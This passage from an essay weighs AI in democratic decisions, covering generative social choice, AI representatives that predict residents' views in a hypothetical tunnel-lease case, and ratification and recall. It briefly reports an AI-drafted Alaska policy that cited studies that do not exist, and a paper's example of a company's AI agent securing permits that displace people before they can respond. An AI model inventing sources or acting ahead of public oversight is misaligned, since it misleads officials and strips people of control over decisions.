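Nobody has shown that this works. According to the essay, statements written for very large groups may be short and bland. It would also be hard to check that a statement supposedly based on 1,000 opinions doesn't include some the model made up. Minority views could also be lost between rounds. If 10% of residents hold a view and are spread evenly, each table has one supporter, and the view never reaches the second round if every table's statement leaves it out. In the small groups, minorities made up 29% of members on average and got 36% of the weight in the machine's revised statements, but that advantage would have to hold in every round.

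Real consultations have used AI more cautiously. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them over about a month. Google's Jigsaw unit then used AI to sort and summarise the results. In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers describes how Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, used a chatbot to explain its proposals before the 2026 lower house election. The chatbot took more than 38,000 questions and collected over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted relief from rising prices, but a sizeable minority doubted the tax cuts that other parties were promising. Team Mirai chose to represent the doubters and won 11 seats. The software helped the party learn quickly what people thought, but politicians still decided how to respond, and voters judged them in the election.

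### Drafts and summaries for governments

In October 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. Councillor Ramiro Rosário then revealed that ChatGPT had written it in seconds from a short prompt. The other councillors hadn't known this when they voted. In 2024, the head of Alaska's state education department used AI to help draft a policy on phones in schools, and the published draft cited academic studies that didn't exist. Journalists found the mistake, and the time they spent checking offset any time the department had saved on writing.

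AI has a better record at summarising public responses. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and it found nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that wider use could save 75,000 days of staff time a year. The tool later sorted over 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours. But the public had about eight weeks to reply, and ministers still had to choose a policy afterwards.

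Even a fast, accurate AI summary of public comments will mislead an agency if most of the comments are fake. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, it received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had generated 7.7 million of them with software.

When AI makes drafting easier, people also have more to consider. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) predicts that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent, partly by drafting the legal text, and that this will erode deliberation. A voter with ten hours to prepare can give an hour to each of ten proposals but only six minutes to each of a hundred. Software reviewers at the company that doubled its output with AI had much the same problem.

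The most useful way to save time may be to notice sooner that there is something to decide. If each electricity contract were 30 pages long, a clerk would have had to read 12,000 pages to discover that the region was committing itself to gas. Software could have added up the contracts on the Saturday and alerted the legislature's leaders that evening. They would still have had to call a session, but they would have had nearly all 12.5 days for it.

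### Generative social choice

The third method requires a model to predict what people would think of something they have not seen. Theories of voting usually start from a fixed list of options. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to extend the list. It predicts how highly each person would rate a new statement, and it writes statements that a given group would rate highly. Let uᵢ(α) be person i's rating of statement α. For a group S and a number r, the model looks for the statement α that maximises

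the r-th highest value of uᵢ(α) among the people in S.

The statement has to satisfy even the least enthusiastic member if r is the size of the whole group, but only one person if r is 1.

Suppose 100 people are to be represented by five statements, so that every 20 people have a claim to one. The process first picks the statement whose 20th highest rating is as high as possible and assigns it to the 20 people who like it best. It then repeats this with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that this can't leave a large, united group unrepresented. If 20 or more people would all give the same statement a rating of at least θ, at least one of them will be assigned a statement they rate at least θ.

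The proof assumes that the model's predictions and drafts are perfect, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They collected 100 Americans' views on abortion policy and reduced them to five statements. When they assigned these statements to a new sample, 84 of 100 people thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is impressive for such a divisive subject, but the five statements disagree with one another, so they describe public opinion without settling what the law should be.

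*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI representatives go further and act. In one of its examples, a powerful company's AI system secures permits for a project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. The paper suggests that representatives could negotiate limits on such projects in real time and give reasons that people can audit. It considers generative social choice only part of the solution, because that method extrapolates from past preferences, treats them as fixed and leaves nobody accountable.

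Edelman and colleagues would record people's values instead. In their interview method, a language model asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether it would be wiser to attend to one thing than another in a particular situation, and their judgements form a map called a *moral graph*. In a trial with a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value didn't win. Edelman and colleagues leave open how representatives could stay legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee them in real time.

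### An offer for the old railway tunnel

Suppose a city builds a representative from interviews with 1,000 randomly chosen residents about housing, energy, transport and parks. One Friday evening, a company's AI agent offers to lease a disused railway tunnel for a data centre and use the waste heat to warm 3,000 homes for free. The offer expires in 48 hours. None of the 1,000 residents has considered such an offer before.

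The model predicts each resident's answer from her interview, what it learned in training about people like her, and the company's description of the offer. It predicts that 580 would accept and 420 would refuse, so the representative accepts. Only the interview came from the resident, so each prediction also depends on whoever trained the model and on the company that wrote the offer.

When AI agents deliberate for people, much of what they say can come from the model rather than the user. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and then joins discussions on its own while the user is absent. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 when agents had first interviewed their users on the topic, though there were only 33 such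 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

Outsiders can also affect what a model has learned. Wichers cites a study in which five leading chatbots kept recommending the Japanese Communist Party to simulated left-leaning voters, although other parties held similar positions. The chatbots could freely read the party's newspaper, while most large Japanese news outlets blocked them.

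To look for errors, the city telephones 100 of the 1,000 residents at random on Saturday and compares their answers with the predictions.

| Prediction | Says she would accept | Says she would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept (58 people) | 36 | 22 |
| Would refuse (42 people) | 5 | 37 |

The model correctly predicted the answers of 73 people out of 100 but got the majority wrong, since only 41 would accept. Its mistakes mostly went in one direction, so they did not cancel out. If 58% of the residents really were in favour, a random sample of 100 would contain 41 or fewer supporters less than once in a thousand tries.

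Many of the 22 explain that their children walk to school through the tunnel. The interviews hadn't covered this, and the company had called the tunnel disused. The city adds the school route to the model's information, runs the predictions again and tests them on 100 different residents. It then withdraws its acceptance, which it can do only if the acceptance was provisional. A record of values might have helped, because a parent who wants her children to get around on their own has a reason to refuse, but the model would still have needed information about the route.

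Habermolt's safeguards would probably have missed this. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email flags the action most likely to misrepresent them. A language model picks that action by comparing the agent's actions with its notes, so it can't detect a problem that the notes leave out. The email could also arrive long after a 48-hour deadline.

Telephone calls are also limited because they record first reactions. In the virtual citizens' assembly, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, and support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%. Tessler and colleagues treat these shifts as exploratory, but a representative that had perfectly predicted every participant's initial opinion would have been wrong about the majority view on two of the nine questions by the end.

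### Who decides through the representative?

Many theorists of democracy think such changes of mind are the reason to deliberate. *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, objects that even if AI could identify people's judgements, nothing would ensure that people had formed them through informed debate as free equals. Debate also gives the losers a reason to accept the result, because they had a chance to win, which they would not have had if a model had merely estimated their views.

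On this basis, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali would keep language models at arm's length from formal democratic decisions but allow them to strengthen the informal debate around those decisions, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) report in *Position*. Enríquez and colleagues agree, and want AI to make information easier to find and arguments easier to follow without taking over citizens' responsibilities.

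If a representative decides instead, the choice moves again, to whoever builds the representative. The builder chooses whom to interview, what to ask and how many predicted approvals are enough. Wichers found such choices even in well-meant tools. Team Mirai's chatbot had a list of blocked terms that limited its answers, and it ran on a model whose limits Anthropic had set. The Habermas Machine's researchers chose the questions for discussion and avoided those likely to provoke offensive comments. On Philip Pettit's account of freedom, a builder's good intentions would not solve this problem, because everyone else would still depend on those intentions.

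Wichers also objects that people who build a machine to find agreement have already decided that agreement is the aim. This seems too strong as a criticism of the experiments. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can record a disagreement, and members were free to reject it. The objection has more force if a government treats such a statement as the public's decision.

Citizens already vote every few years and let officials decide in between, an arrangement that Sorota calls a "paradigm of deference" in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*. Sorota fears that it has prepared people to defer to AI, but a defender of AI representatives could cite it to argue that they would be nothing new. One difference is that residents can argue with a councillor before she votes and remove her afterwards. If an elected council commissions the AI representative, publishes its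 questions and can overrule it, residents keep those powers over the council. They have far less influence over a representative that a company sells to fifty cities.

### Provisional decisions, ratification and recall

The usual reply to the objection is that fast decisions needn't be final. In the tunnel case, the representative could accept the offer provisionally for 30 days. Nobody could start building during that time, and the acceptance would lapse unless the council ratified it. People would deliberate after the decision but before it became hard to undo. The company might refuse those terms, or offer less heat because the council could still back out.

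Italy has long had a rule like this for its government. In urgent cases, ministers can issue a decree that has the force of law immediately, but it loses its effect retroactively unless parliament turns it into law within 60 days. By the 1990s, governments were reissuing decrees that parliament had not approved in time, and the Constitutional Court banned this in 1996. A city would need a similar ban, because otherwise its representative could keep the tunnel closed for years by renewing the closure every 30 days.

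Ratification also fails if there is too much to ratify. If a council can properly debate ten matters a month but receives 1,000, it will have to let most of them lapse or approve them unread. The representative should therefore act alone only where residents can easily reverse the result, or where a real deadline would otherwise settle the matter by default.

A right of recall would let residents intervene without waiting for the council. If 50 of the 1,000 objected, for example, the decision could be suspended until the council met. Each resident could also correct or withdraw her own record. These rights are little use to someone who doesn't know that her representative has acted, so the city would have to notify people promptly and in plain language, but not so often that they stopped reading the notices.

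### The steps that stay slow

AI can shorten only some of the steps in a public decision. If it can speed up a share a of the process by a factor of k, a decision that used to take T months will take

T × (1 − a + a/k)

months. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly with 99 members began to consider abortion in November 2016, and about 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution in May 2018, 18 months later. If AI had done a fifth of that work in no time at all, the process would still have taken more than 14 months.

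The assembly spent five weekends on abortion, spread over five months. A parliamentary committee then examined its recommendations, and both sides campaigned before the vote. Some of that time was spent waiting for the next meeting, and a determined government could have shortened those waits without AI. Waiting can be very wasteful. The essay on the Habermas Machine describes a revision of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys that took 20 years, though patients and doctors widely praised the result.

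Reading time is harder to cut. At 240 words a minute, a 300-page bill with 400 words on each page takes over eight hours to read. A legislator can read a five-minute summary instead, but then someone or something else chooses which clauses get her attention. Persuasion takes at least as long because people have to hear an argument from somebody they trust, discuss it with others and come back with objections. Enríquez and colleagues call deliberation "inherently slow" and think that speeding it up would sacrifice the changes of mind that make it valuable. The argument about asymmetric acceleration depends on the same limit.

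Some designers slow people down on purpose. In 2024, Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues held four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, where people deliberated with the help of an AI platform (*From Efficiency to Deliberation*, 2026). They built in "meaningful frictions", interruptions that made participants stop and question the software's assumptions. They worry that people who let AI select their information may lose the ability to challenge it.

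Elections can't go much faster either. A British general election takes 25 working days from the dissolution of parliament to the vote, and parties and voters need most of that time to campaign and listen. Even a very efficient public would need days to decide a narrow question and weeks to change its government. That might have been fast enough for the electricity contracts, but it would not help a grid operator whose software has two seconds to choose which neighbourhood loses power.
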